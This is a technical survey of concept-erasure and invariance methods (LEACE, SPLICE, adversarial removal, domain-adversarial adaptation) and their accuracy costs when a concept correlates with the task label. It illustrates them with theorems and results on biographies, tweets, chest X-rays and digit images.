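Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove in their Theorem 2 that all projections with the same kernel lead to the same predictions, whatever their range, if engineers retrain the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on the size of its weights).

The reason is short. Let P and P′ be two projections with the same kernel. The part of *h* that P removes, h − Ph, lies in that kernel, so P′ sends it to zero too. Therefore

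P′h = P′(Ph),

and P′h is a linear function of Ph. By the same argument, Ph is a linear function of P′h. Any score that a linear classifier can compute from one representation, another linear classifier can compute from the other. Training that finds the best classifier therefore ends with the same predictions.

After retraining without a penalty, no matrix that guarantees linear guardedness can achieve a lower training loss than plain mean projection. Any such matrix must send g to zero, and sending other directions to zero as well only removes more information.

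The range matters again if the last layer stays frozen or if its training includes a penalty on large weights. In the example, producing the score x₁ requires a sum of squared weights of at least 1 after mean projection, 0.5 after LEACE and 0.2 after SPLICE, so the penalty for using the core feature is smallest after SPLICE. The range can also matter when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, because training then tends to favour small weights even without a penalty, as in Khani and Liang's proof.

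### The biographies

Bias in Bios is a collection of short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Belrose and colleagues took the representations from BERT's last layer, erased gender with LEACE and predicted the profession. For each profession, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. They measured bias as the root mean square of these gaps.

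| | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, then refitting the classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 points of lost accuracy, but it also undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. This can happen because linear guardedness equalises the group means over all biographies, while the gap compares women and men within one profession. Gender can still be detectable among the nurses or the surgeons, and a new classifier can use it.

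Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters simplified the task to predicting whether a person is a professor, to control the correlation between gender and profession. They built training sets of 75,000 biographies in which gender and profession matched in 50% to 90% of cases. In the test set the share was always 50%, so gender didn't help predict profession there. A method that removed only gender would therefore not lower accuracy on this test.

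At 90%, LEACE left 7% of the covariance between the representation and the profession label. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as mean projection for a concept with two values, left 0.1%. SPLICE preserves all of this covariance by design, and it predicted the profession better than the other erasure methods. By Theorem 2, if the classifier is retrained, retaining the covariance can give such an advantage only when there is also a penalty on the weights or training stops short of the best fit.

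### Keeping the covariance without keeping the information

A hypothetical case shows what SPLICE cannot preserve. Suppose the representation has two coordinates. The first, *f*, is the profession label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, *c*, is the person's gender (also +1 or −1). Half the people are professors and half are women. The gender and profession labels match for 90% of the people in the training data, so their correlation is 0.8.

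LEACE reduces the two coordinates to the single number f − 0.8c. SPLICE keeps two copies of the same number, one multiplied by 2.78 and the other by 2.22. Multiplying restores the covariance with the label but also enlarges the noise by the same factors.

| Examples | Classifier using only *f*, before erasure | Retrained after LEACE or SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 97.7% | 65.5% |
| Conflicting | 97.7% | Nearly 100% |
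| All, 90% aligned | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| All, 50% aligned | 97.7% | 82.8% |

Subtracting 0.8c lowers the profession signal from 1 to 0.2 in an aligned example, so the noise often outweighs it, and raises the signal from 1 to 1.8 in a conflicting example. The erasure therefore reduces accuracy on aligned examples, and overall accuracy falls even on balanced test data.

Deleting *c* and keeping *f* would not have lowered this classifier's accuracy. But *f* alone still predicts gender, because profession does, so deletion does not achieve linear guardedness. Linear guardedness requires marginal invariance, though only of the means, and this requirement causes much of the accuracy loss.

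SPLICE has no solution when g and t point in the same direction, because P would have to send the same vector both to zero and to itself. When the two directions are nearly the same, its projection stretches the data severely. In this example, the larger multiplier is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between gender and profession. The multiplier rises from 2.8 when gender and profession match in 90% of cases to 25 when they match in 99%.

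### Chest tubes and the unavoidable loss

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose the task label and the concept are correlated and the representation linearly guards the concept. Then any linear score whose average differs between positive and negative examples must also differ, on average, between the concept groups among examples with the same label.

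Let β be the difference between the two groups' base rates, and suppose that positive examples score *d* higher than negative ones in each group. The group with the higher base rate would then have an average score βd higher than the other's. Guardedness requires equal averages, so every score in that group has to drop by βd relative to the other group. This shrinks the distance between aligned positives and aligned negatives from *d* to (1 − β)d and increases the distance between conflicting ones to (1 + β)d.

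He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one. A new classifier was trained on each representation, and the treated-lung row is calculated from the published differences.

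| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated lungs against images with neither condition nor tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated lungs against the same images | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Small neural network, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Performance fell most on treated lungs, the aligned positives, as the formula predicts. A hospital might accept that, since the staff already know about patients with a tube. But the linear classifier also got worse at finding untreated lungs among images without tubes. None of those images shows the shortcut, so the erasure must have removed some evidence of the disease itself.

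SPLICE did not help here. Its results for retrained linear classifiers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, close to the exact equality in Theorem 2.

The last column shows results for He and colleagues' own method, which has a different goal. It equalises the means only among images with the same diagnosis, which is class-conditional invariance applied to the means. It avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss for linear classifiers. Within each diagnosis, attackers could infer the presence of a tube about as well as after LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). However, the representation again reveals whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube.

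The benefit of erasing within each label depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated. Erasing within each label clearly helped only in the most correlated third of pairs, and the improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

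Changing the representation before erasing anything can also reduce the loss. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation that separates the concept from the task, then apply existing erasure methods. This raised worst-group accuracy by about 22 points on average and left a similar amount of the concept recoverable. Theorem 2 does not rule this out, because it compares projections of one fixed representation. The result from He et al. still applies to any representation that linearly guards a correlated concept.

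### Frozen language models

When engineers erase a concept inside a language model, they usually leave the later layers unchanged, so the choice of range should matter. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this on Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by their occupations. Some fit gender stereotypes and others contradict them. SPLICE performed best on two of three Llama models, but it did worse when applied to more layers.

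Belrose and colleagues provide a larger comparison between ranges, with part of speech as the concept instead of gender. They removed it from the input to every layer of seven language models using LEACE or SAL, which both remove only the directions that covary with the concept at each layer. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Guessing words from their frequency alone would give 2.90. LEACE raised the loss less than SAL in all seven models, perhaps partly because it preserves the mean of the representations, which the tested version of SAL does not.

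A projection that moves the representations less on average can still be unstable. In some models, repeated LEACE projections made the representations grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. This can happen because the slanted projections of LEACE and SPLICE can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection such as SAL's never does. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending LEACE with SAL where necessary. Such stretching might also explain why SPLICE did worse over several layers, but the Winobias results don't establish the cause.

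### What non-linear classifiers can still recover

Zero covariance does not rule out non-linear patterns. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, for example, the two numbers that determine the label linearly guard it without any erasure, yet a small neural network can learn the rule.

The same happens with real images. After applying LEACE to four image models' representations of the celebrity photographs, He and colleagues tried to recover the erased attributes. On new images, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, where 0.5 is guessing, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear scores were slightly above 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the projection.

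The loss of accuracy is just as specific to linear classifiers. On the chest X-rays, LEACE lowered the score for collapsed lungs by 0.176 for the linear classifier but only 0.021 for the small neural network. A non-linear classifier can recover most of the task information that the projection hides, but it can often recover the concept too.

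## Training against an adversary: author gender and race in tweets

Projecting a concept out of a representation doesn't change the network that produced the representation, and a non-linear classifier can often still recover the concept. *Adversarial removal* instead trains the network itself so that a second classifier, which may be non-linear, predicts the concept poorly. In experiments on tweets, this usually removed only part of the concept and often lowered accuracy by two or three points. In one experiment on artificial text, it made a classifier depend on a concept that it didn't use after ordinary training.

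### How the training works

The model has three parts. An encoder *h* turns a text *x* into a representation, a main-task classifier c_m predicts the main-task label y_m from it, and an *adversary* c_p predicts the concept label y_p from the same representation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder processes a batch of texts, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. The computer adjusts each classifier to lower its own loss.
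3. It adjusts the encoder to lower the main-task loss and raise the adversary's loss.

The encoder and the main-task classifier therefore minimise

L(c_m(h(x)), y_m) − λ L(c_p(h(x)), y_p),

while the adversary minimises L(c_p(h(x)), y_p). The strength λ sets how much the encoder gives up on the main task to make the concept harder to predict.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary combines the two objectives. It passes the representation on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder. If g_λ stands for this layer, engineers can train all three parts at once by minimising

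L(c_m(h(x)), y_m) + L(c_p(g_λ(h(x))), y_p).

The two gradients that reach the encoder can conflict, and a step that improves the main task may also improve the adversary's predictions. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, therefore subtract the part of the main-task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Their adversary also receives only the model's prediction rather than its whole representation.

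### An adversary at chance level

The adversary's accuracy during training can be misleading. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The concepts were the tweet author's race (with dialect as a stand-in), gender and age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, to predict the concept from the encoder's representations.

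In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 epochs, which would suggest that no information about race was left. But an attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed. The attacker trains after the encoder has stopped changing, so the encoder can't adapt to counter it as it did with the adversary.

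| Main task and concept | Main task, no adversary | Main task, adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| Sentiment, race (skewed) | 79.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 60.6% |

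The concept and the main-task label are unrelated in the first four rows, but in the last row they match in 80% of the tweets, so race helps to predict sentiment. Without that help, accuracy was 67.4%, and removing the shortcut completely should have lowered accuracy to about that level. It fell only to 76.8%, so the classifier was probably still using much of the shortcut.

Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. At λ = 5, the network did not learn sentiment, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the unskewed data, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task. On the skewed tweets, larger adversaries left more information about race than the standard one did.

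Some of the remaining information about race was in rare words. The tweets for which the attackers almost always identified the author's race correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appear too rarely in training for the adversary to affect them much.

### Why training may prefer an encoder that uses the concept

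Kumar and colleagues prove that the adversary's accuracy can be exactly what a successful removal would give while the encoder still uses the concept. Their Theorem 3.3 keeps the setting of their proof about probes: a frozen representation that splits neatly into main-task features z_m and concept features z_p, with z_p enough to predict the concept perfectly. It also assumes that:

- Training changes only a linear layer placed after the frozen representation.
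- A linear rule can predict the main-task label perfectly from z_m.
- The main-task classifier and the adversary are linear and have no constant term.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best clean main-task classifier, the concept features also separate the main-task labels.

A linear classifier uses only one direction of its input, so the proof reduces the trainable layer to a single number ζ (zeta). The main-task classifier's score is ζ and the adversary's is βζ, where β is a weight that the adversary learns. The desired layer computes ζ = w · z_m. The undesired one mixes in some of the concept, just as the maximum-margin probe mixes in main-task features:

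ζ = α (w · z_m) + |w| √(1 − α²) (e · z_p),

where e is a direction of length one that separates the nearest examples. If α is slightly less than 1, the main task has a larger margin than with the desired layer. Both layers get every main-task label right, so ζ has the same sign in both for every example. The adversary's prediction depends only on the sign of βζ, so for a given sign of β its accuracy is the same too.

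Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with profession as the main task and gender as the concept, each plotted on its own axis. They project the examples onto two directions, one along the profession axis and one slanted towards gender. Both directions give 100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender, but the slanted one has the larger margin.

The same thing happens when the labels are correlated. In the hypothetical example below, *m* is the profession coordinate and *c* is the gender coordinate. The example lists only the data points with positive labels, and each has a mirror image with a negative label.

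| Example | Share | Straight direction, score *m* | Slanted direction, score 0.8*m* + 0.6*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, *c* = 1 (aligned) | 80% | 1 | 1.4 |
| *m* = 3, *c* = −1 (conflicting) | 20% | 3 | 1.8 |

Both directions classify every profession correctly, and an adversary that predicts gender from the sign of the score is right 80% of the time with either. The slanted direction raises the smallest margin from 1 to 1.4, so maximum-margin training on the main task would produce it.

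However, training depends on the loss, which can differ even when accuracy is equal. With the logistic loss, the best adversary in this example has a loss of 0.69 on the straight direction, about the same as guessing, and 0.56 on the slanted one. The reversed gradient therefore pushes against the slanted direction. The main-task loss pushes toward it, because that loss is 0.21 on the slanted direction and 0.26 on the straight one. Overall, training favors the slanted direction only if λ is below about 0.4.

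The theorem for the combined objective needs two more assumptions. The main-task and concept labels must match on the examples nearest to the clean classifier's boundary, and the concept features must help the main task on its hardest examples more than they help the adversary on its own hardest ones. If both hold and the loss is measured by margins, a slightly slanted layer scores better on the objective than the desired one, so training would move away from the desired layer even if it started there.

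### The floor on the adversary's accuracy

In the example, the adversary still predicts gender with 80% accuracy from the straight direction, which ignores gender. If a representation reveals the main-task label, an adversary can use that label as its prediction of the concept. It will be right on the share κ of examples where the two labels are aligned, which is 80% here. An accuracy of 50% is therefore the wrong target when the labels are correlated.

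Pushing the adversary below κ costs accuracy on the main task. Suppose that the adversary sees only the main-task predictions, that both labels are balanced, and that errors are equally common for positive and negative labels. If the main-task accuracy is A₁ on aligned examples and A₂ on conflicting ones, the predictions match the concept in a share

κA₁ + (1 − κ)(1 − A₂)

of cases. If this share has to be 50%, the overall accuracy on the main task can be at most 1.5 − κ, or 70% when κ is 0.8. That best case has 100% accuracy on conflicting examples and 62.5% on aligned ones, so the aligned majority bears the whole cost. A classifier that was equally accurate on both would have to drop to 50%.

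One way to avoid the floor is to give the adversary the true main-task label as an extra input, as Zhang and colleagues do for equalised odds. The adversary can then reach κ from the label alone, so the reversed gradient acts only on what the model's prediction adds to the label. A perfect classifier's predictions add nothing, so it receives no penalty. Elazar and Goldberg avoided the same problem in their measurements by training and testing every attacker on balanced tweets, where sentiment could not help it predict the author's race.

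### Results on four datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial removal on the same four datasets as null-space projection, but did not freeze the language model. They trained the encoder, the main-task classifier and the adversary together for 20 epochs with three random seeds, and compared the results with ordinary training of the same length. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and reported the one that lowered the spuriousness score most without hurting the main task, so the failures are unlikely to come from a poorly chosen λ.

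| Dataset | Main task and concept | Spuriousness score compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, negation words | Lower at every κ, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Mentions, gender | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment, race | No significant reduction |
| Synthetic text | Number words, sentence length | Higher when labels were noisy |

On MultiNLI, the accuracy of the concept classifier stopped falling near κ, as expected from the floor. That accuracy alone could not show whether the negation features were gone, but they apparently were not, because no adversary strength brought the spuriousness score to zero. An appendix describes the results on tweets slightly more favourably, as a partial reduction. Replacing RoBERTa with BERT gave similar results.

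Adversarial training did the clearest harm on the synthetic text. When 10% or 30% of the labels were deliberately flipped, the classifier scored zero after ordinary training but above zero after adversarial training, and the latter score rose with κ. Without flipped labels, it scored zero under both methods. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the classifier's reliance on sentence length.

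Kumar and colleagues also started adversarial training from a classifier that was already clean. They first trained it for six epochs on MultiNLI data with κ = 0.5, and its score was low. From the seventh epoch, they added the adversary and switched to data with correlated labels, and the score began to rise.

Either the adversary or the correlated data could have caused this result, because the method and the data changed at the same time. Ordinary training on correlated MultiNLI data produces a classifier that relies on negation even more. The adversary therefore failed to prevent this reliance, but it may not have caused it. The matching experiment on synthetic text is stronger evidence against the method, because ordinary training on those data produced a classifier that did not rely on the shortcut, even at high correlations.

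### What the score implies for conflicting examples

The spuriousness score is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is more or less accurate than the clean one on the conflicting examples. If the clean classifier gets 80% of them right, classifiers that get 60% and 100% right have the same score. The one at 60% probably follows the shortcut, while the one at 100% may be using the concept in reverse. A very strong adversary would encourage this reversal, because the easiest way to reach 50% is to favour the conflicting examples.

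On MultiNLI, ordinary training presumably leaves accuracy on conflicting pairs too low, so the lower score after adversarial training most likely means that these pairs gained accuracy without reaching the clean level. Conflicting tweets can have gained little accuracy. On the synthetic text, changing a sentence's length changed the predictions more after adversarial training, which confirms that the classifier had begun to use length. Separate accuracy figures for aligned and conflicting examples would show the direction of the effect.

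### Which dialect loses accuracy

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) reports accuracy by group for a related task, classifying tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful, with dialect as the concept. It tests gradient reversal and an alternating method. The alternating method trains the adversary while the encoder is frozen, then trains the encoder until the frozen adversary's output is close to 0.5. It repeats these two steps for ten rounds.

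When each dialect kept its original mix of labels, neither method did much to narrow the gap between dialects in how often the model mistook normal tweets for abuse. The methods worked better when Iftimie and Zinn selected training tweets so that both dialects had the same mix:

| Training method | African American English | White-aligned English | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 80.3% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
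| Alternating | 80.7% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Gradient reversal | 80.9% | 73.6% | 74.9% |

Gradient reversal reduced the gap between dialects in the share of normal tweets recognised as normal from 19.9 to 15.0 points. Most of this reduction came from more false alarms on White-aligned tweets rather than fewer on African American ones. The smaller demographic group gained at most 0.6 points of accuracy, while the larger group lost 3.6.

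### Methods without an adversary

Adversarial removal does not seem to have become much more reliable since. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several methods, including a newer adversarial one, adversarial scrubbing. On fine-tuned BERT models, the best of the older methods still left non-linear attackers able to predict race in both tweet tasks, and gender in biographies, 12 to 14 points better than chance.

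Their own method, Obliviator, doesn't use an adversary. It minimises a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent, and it works in several rounds to preserve more of the information useful for the main task. It reduced attackers' accuracy to about chance. On the tweets, it did this with little loss of main-task accuracy when it could use the main-task labels. On biographies, accuracy fell less for representations from DeepSeek, a newer language model, than for those from BERT, so part of the trade-off depends on how the model arranges its information.

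Other recent methods also replace the adversary with a direct comparison of distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) learns a projection that gives the representations nearly the same distribution for every value of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder whose output is independent of the concept, and a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from that output and the concept label. The rebuilding requirement keeps the encoder from discarding anything else. In the paper's tests, this method preserved more main-task performance than Obliviator at the same level of removal.

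Even with better optimisation, removing an attribute lowers accuracy when it is correlated with the task label. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator lost more accuracy on sentiment as they increased the skew between sentiment and race. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence, but any form of marginal invariance loses some accuracy when base rates differ, so some loss would remain even with perfect estimates. Simai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their method's guarantees require the concept to be independent of everything worth keeping. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

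## Aligning two sources of digit images whose label shares differ

Training can also try to hide the source of the data, such as the hospital that took an X-ray or the scanner that read an envelope. Engineers often have labels for one source but need a model for another, so they train the network to make the two look alike. This can raise accuracy on the unlabelled source by many points. It helps much less when the labels occur in different proportions in the two sources, and in one detailed test the accuracy losses were on labels that were rare in the labelled source.

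### Domain adaptation

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, a model learns from labelled examples from a *source domain* and unlabelled examples from a *target domain*, where it is meant to be used. Ganin and colleagues described one widely used method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), in 2016. It uses gradient reversal, as in the experiments on tweets, but its adversary predicts which domain an example came from. The main-task classifier trains only on the source. If the adversary does no better than chance, the representations have roughly the same distribution in both domains, which is marginal invariance with the domain as the group.

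The usual justification is an upper bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Leaving out a term for limited data, it is

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + λ*,

where λ* is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Training reduces the first two terms. Nobody can compute λ* without target labels, as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out, and aligning the domains can increase it.

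### A perfect alignment that gets every target label wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises λ* from 0 to its worst possible value. Each input is a single number *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The last column of the table shows a variant, not in the paper, that represents a target input as 2 − *x*.

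| Inputs | Label | Shifted representation | Mirrored representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Source, −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Target, 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Target, 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

Before the shift, the rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right on every example in both domains. After it, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no adversary can tell them apart, but they have opposite labels at each point. Any prediction is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, so one with no source errors is wrong on every target example.

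The mirrored representation aligns the domains just as perfectly, and the same classifier then makes no errors in either. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs aren't enough to tell the two representations apart, so training doesn't favour the one that works.

### The lower bound

In this example, half the examples in each domain have label 1, so the failure has nothing to do with label shares. When the shares differ, perfect alignment always causes errors, just as marginal invariance does for demographic groups with different base rates. Zhao and colleagues prove that

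ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. The terms are:

- ε_S and ε_T are the error rates of one classifier on the source and the target.
- d(Y_S, Y_T) is the distance between the label shares in the two domains. Engineers cannot change it, because it depends only on the data.
- d(Z_S, Z_T) is the distance between the distributions of the representations, which alignment tries to reduce to zero.

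Both distances are Jensen-Shannon distances. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions is the square root of the mean of their Kullback-Leibler divergences (in bits) from the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The proof compares label shares with prediction shares. The classifier sees only the representation, so its prediction shares can't differ between domains by more than the representations do. Within each domain, the distance between the prediction shares and the true label shares is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality,

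d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T,

and the bound follows because (√ε_S + √ε_T)² is at most 2(ε_S + ε_T). Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the theorem from two labels to any number.

*On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Li, Murias and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the bound with a source that contains 10% ones and 90% zeros and a target that contains 90% ones and 10% zeros. If the classifier is perfect, the adversary's accuracy is therefore at least 90%, but DANN pushes it towards 50%. With perfect alignment, the theorem implies a total error of at least 27%.

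The theorem is correct but loose, since direct counting gives a much higher minimum error. After perfect alignment, the classifier must predict "one" equally often in both domains. If it makes no source errors, it labels 10% of the target images as ones, although 90% of them are ones. At least 80% of the target images are therefore ones that it mislabels as zeros. These errors fall on the label that is rare in the source and common in the target.

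### A quick rise and a slow decline

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three collections of digit images: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from mail) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They trained a small DANN with two convolutional layers to adapt from USPS to MNIST, USPS to SVHN, SVHN to MNIST and SVHN to USPS.

In all four cases, accuracy on the target rose in fewer than ten iterations and then fell gradually, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising throughout. The decline was more gradual than the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw with repeated projections. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to training the representation and the adversary for too long when the label shares differ.

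The four curves are consistent with the bound but weak evidence for this explanation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report a squared distance of only 0.0066 between the label shares of MNIST and USPS, so the theorem's lower bound on the total error is less than half a percentage point. The true minimum may be higher, as in the example with zeros and ones. But the experiment had no comparison with equal label shares, and the network might have matched the wrong classes for other reasons, as in the one-dimensional example.

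In a further test, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS collection. In another, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The decline was stronger in both tests, as the theory predicts, and much larger than the variation across five runs.

A gradual decline also makes it hard to decide when to stop training, because engineers have no target labels to tell them when accuracy peaks. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation with Domain-Invariant Predictors* (2020) proposes estimating the target error without labels, partly to help with this decision.

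### Which digits lose accuracy

Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured accuracy for each digit. They kept only 30% of the images of digits 0 to 4 in USPS, the source dataset, and adapted a model to the full MNIST collection.

| Digit in the target | No adaptation | DANN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 95.8% | +2.9 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 70.8% | −1.8 |
| 2 | 93.3% | 89.8% | −3.5 |
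| 3 | 68.5% | 63.3% | −5.2 |
| 4 | 97.2% | 78.2% | −19.0 |
| 5 | 89.0% | 91.3% | +2.3 |
| 6 | 69.1% | 91.7% | +22.7 |
| 7 | 73.5% | 94.1% | +20.6 |
| 8 | 64.4% | 95.2% | +30.8 |
| 9 | 17.6% | 92.4% | +74.8 |
| All | 74.5% | 86.7% | +12.2 |

Alignment raised average accuracy by 12 points but lowered it on four of the five digits that were scarce in the source. These digits made up a larger share of the target than of the source, so the network moved some of them onto the representations of plentiful digits with similar shapes. It misclassified 26% of threes as fives, 18% of fours as nines and 16% of ones as eights. Accuracy on zeros, the fifth scarce digit, did not fall, probably because USPS had so many zeros to begin with that their share was still close to the target's.

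DANN evidently aligned the domains only partly. Its target error was 13%, whereas perfect alignment with these label shares would give a total error of roughly 20% or more, by direct counting. Aligning the domains further would have caused DANN to mislabel more of the scarce digits.

### Reweighting the labels

The obvious correction is to give the source the target's label shares before comparing the domains. Each source example with label *y* gets the weight

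w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y),

its share in the target divided by its share in the source. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains among examples with the same label, the weighted source and the target match exactly. The aim is now class-conditional invariance, which a perfect classifier can satisfy. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it keeps the total error on the two domains at or below twice the source error on the worst class.

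Engineers can estimate the unknown target shares from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of the ones and 90% of the zeros in a balanced source, and predicts "one" for 66% of the target images. If *p* is the true share of ones in the target, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.66, so *p* is 70%. Ones in the source then get a weight of 1.4 and zeros 0.6.

This estimate assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both domains, which is part of what the training is supposed to achieve. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore update the weights repeatedly during training. The weights can still settle on wrong values, because once the network makes no errors on the source data and has matched the domains under some set of weights, the estimate returns those same weights.

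The table shows average accuracy for adaptation between MNIST and USPS in both directions. In the last column, the source again had only 30% of the digits 0 to 4. CDAN is a variant in which the adversary receives the representation combined with the classifier's predictions, which encourages alignment within each predicted class.

| Method | Original shares | Skewed source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2% | 75.7% |
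| DANN | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| DANN, estimated weights | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| DANN, true weights | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| CDAN | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| CDAN, estimated weights | 95.9% | 93.2% |

Estimated weights recovered most of the accuracy that DANN lost to the skew in label shares. Without weights, CDAN lost less than DANN, but it still needed them because an adversary that receives the predictions can also detect a difference in label shares. These comparisons use the best accuracy at any point in training, so they leave out the later decline.

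The weights also allow a comparison that the 2019 learning curves lacked. On the skewed digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, while accuracy with estimated or true weights kept rising. Applying the true weights to the alignment alone raised DANN's best accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while applying them to the classifier's loss alone raised it to 84.5%. This is good evidence that matching unequal label shares caused most of DANN's loss of accuracy on these data.

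The benefit of weighting grew with the difference in label shares. Across 100 versions of the MNIST-to-USPS task with different shares, DANN with estimated weights beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with fours and nines. Their source had 20% fours, and they varied the share in the target from 10% to 90%. DANN did well when the shares were similar and worse as they diverged, even though the researchers had tuned the adversary's strength for the best result. Their method, which also estimates the target shares and reweights the source, performed well throughout, and its estimates were off by at most 5 points.

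### When alignment helps

DANN was still better than no adaptation on the skewed digits in the table, but it can be worse with a simpler network and a stronger skew. In *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to tell two digits apart, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. They removed some of one digit's images from the source and averaged the results over all 45 pairs of digits.

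| Share of one digit kept in the source | No adaptation | DANN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.9% | 86.7% | +1.8 |
| 30% | 83.4% | 78.1% | −5.3 |
| 20% | 72.8% | 64.2% | −8.6 |
| 10% | 53.6% | 47.3% | −6.3 |

The skew also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy, so only the last column shows the accuracy lost to alignment. In the other direction, from USPS to MNIST with nothing removed, alignment raised accuracy by 6.1 points.

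Even in the skewed cases, DANN's training had succeeded by the usual measures, with at least 95% accuracy on the source and an adversary that was right about half the time. Imani and colleagues then gave each target image the label of the source image with the nearest representation. These labels were correct 78% of the time when 30% of the digit's images were left, and 70% of the time when 10% were left. The network had placed many target images near source images of the other digit, as in the one-dimensional example.

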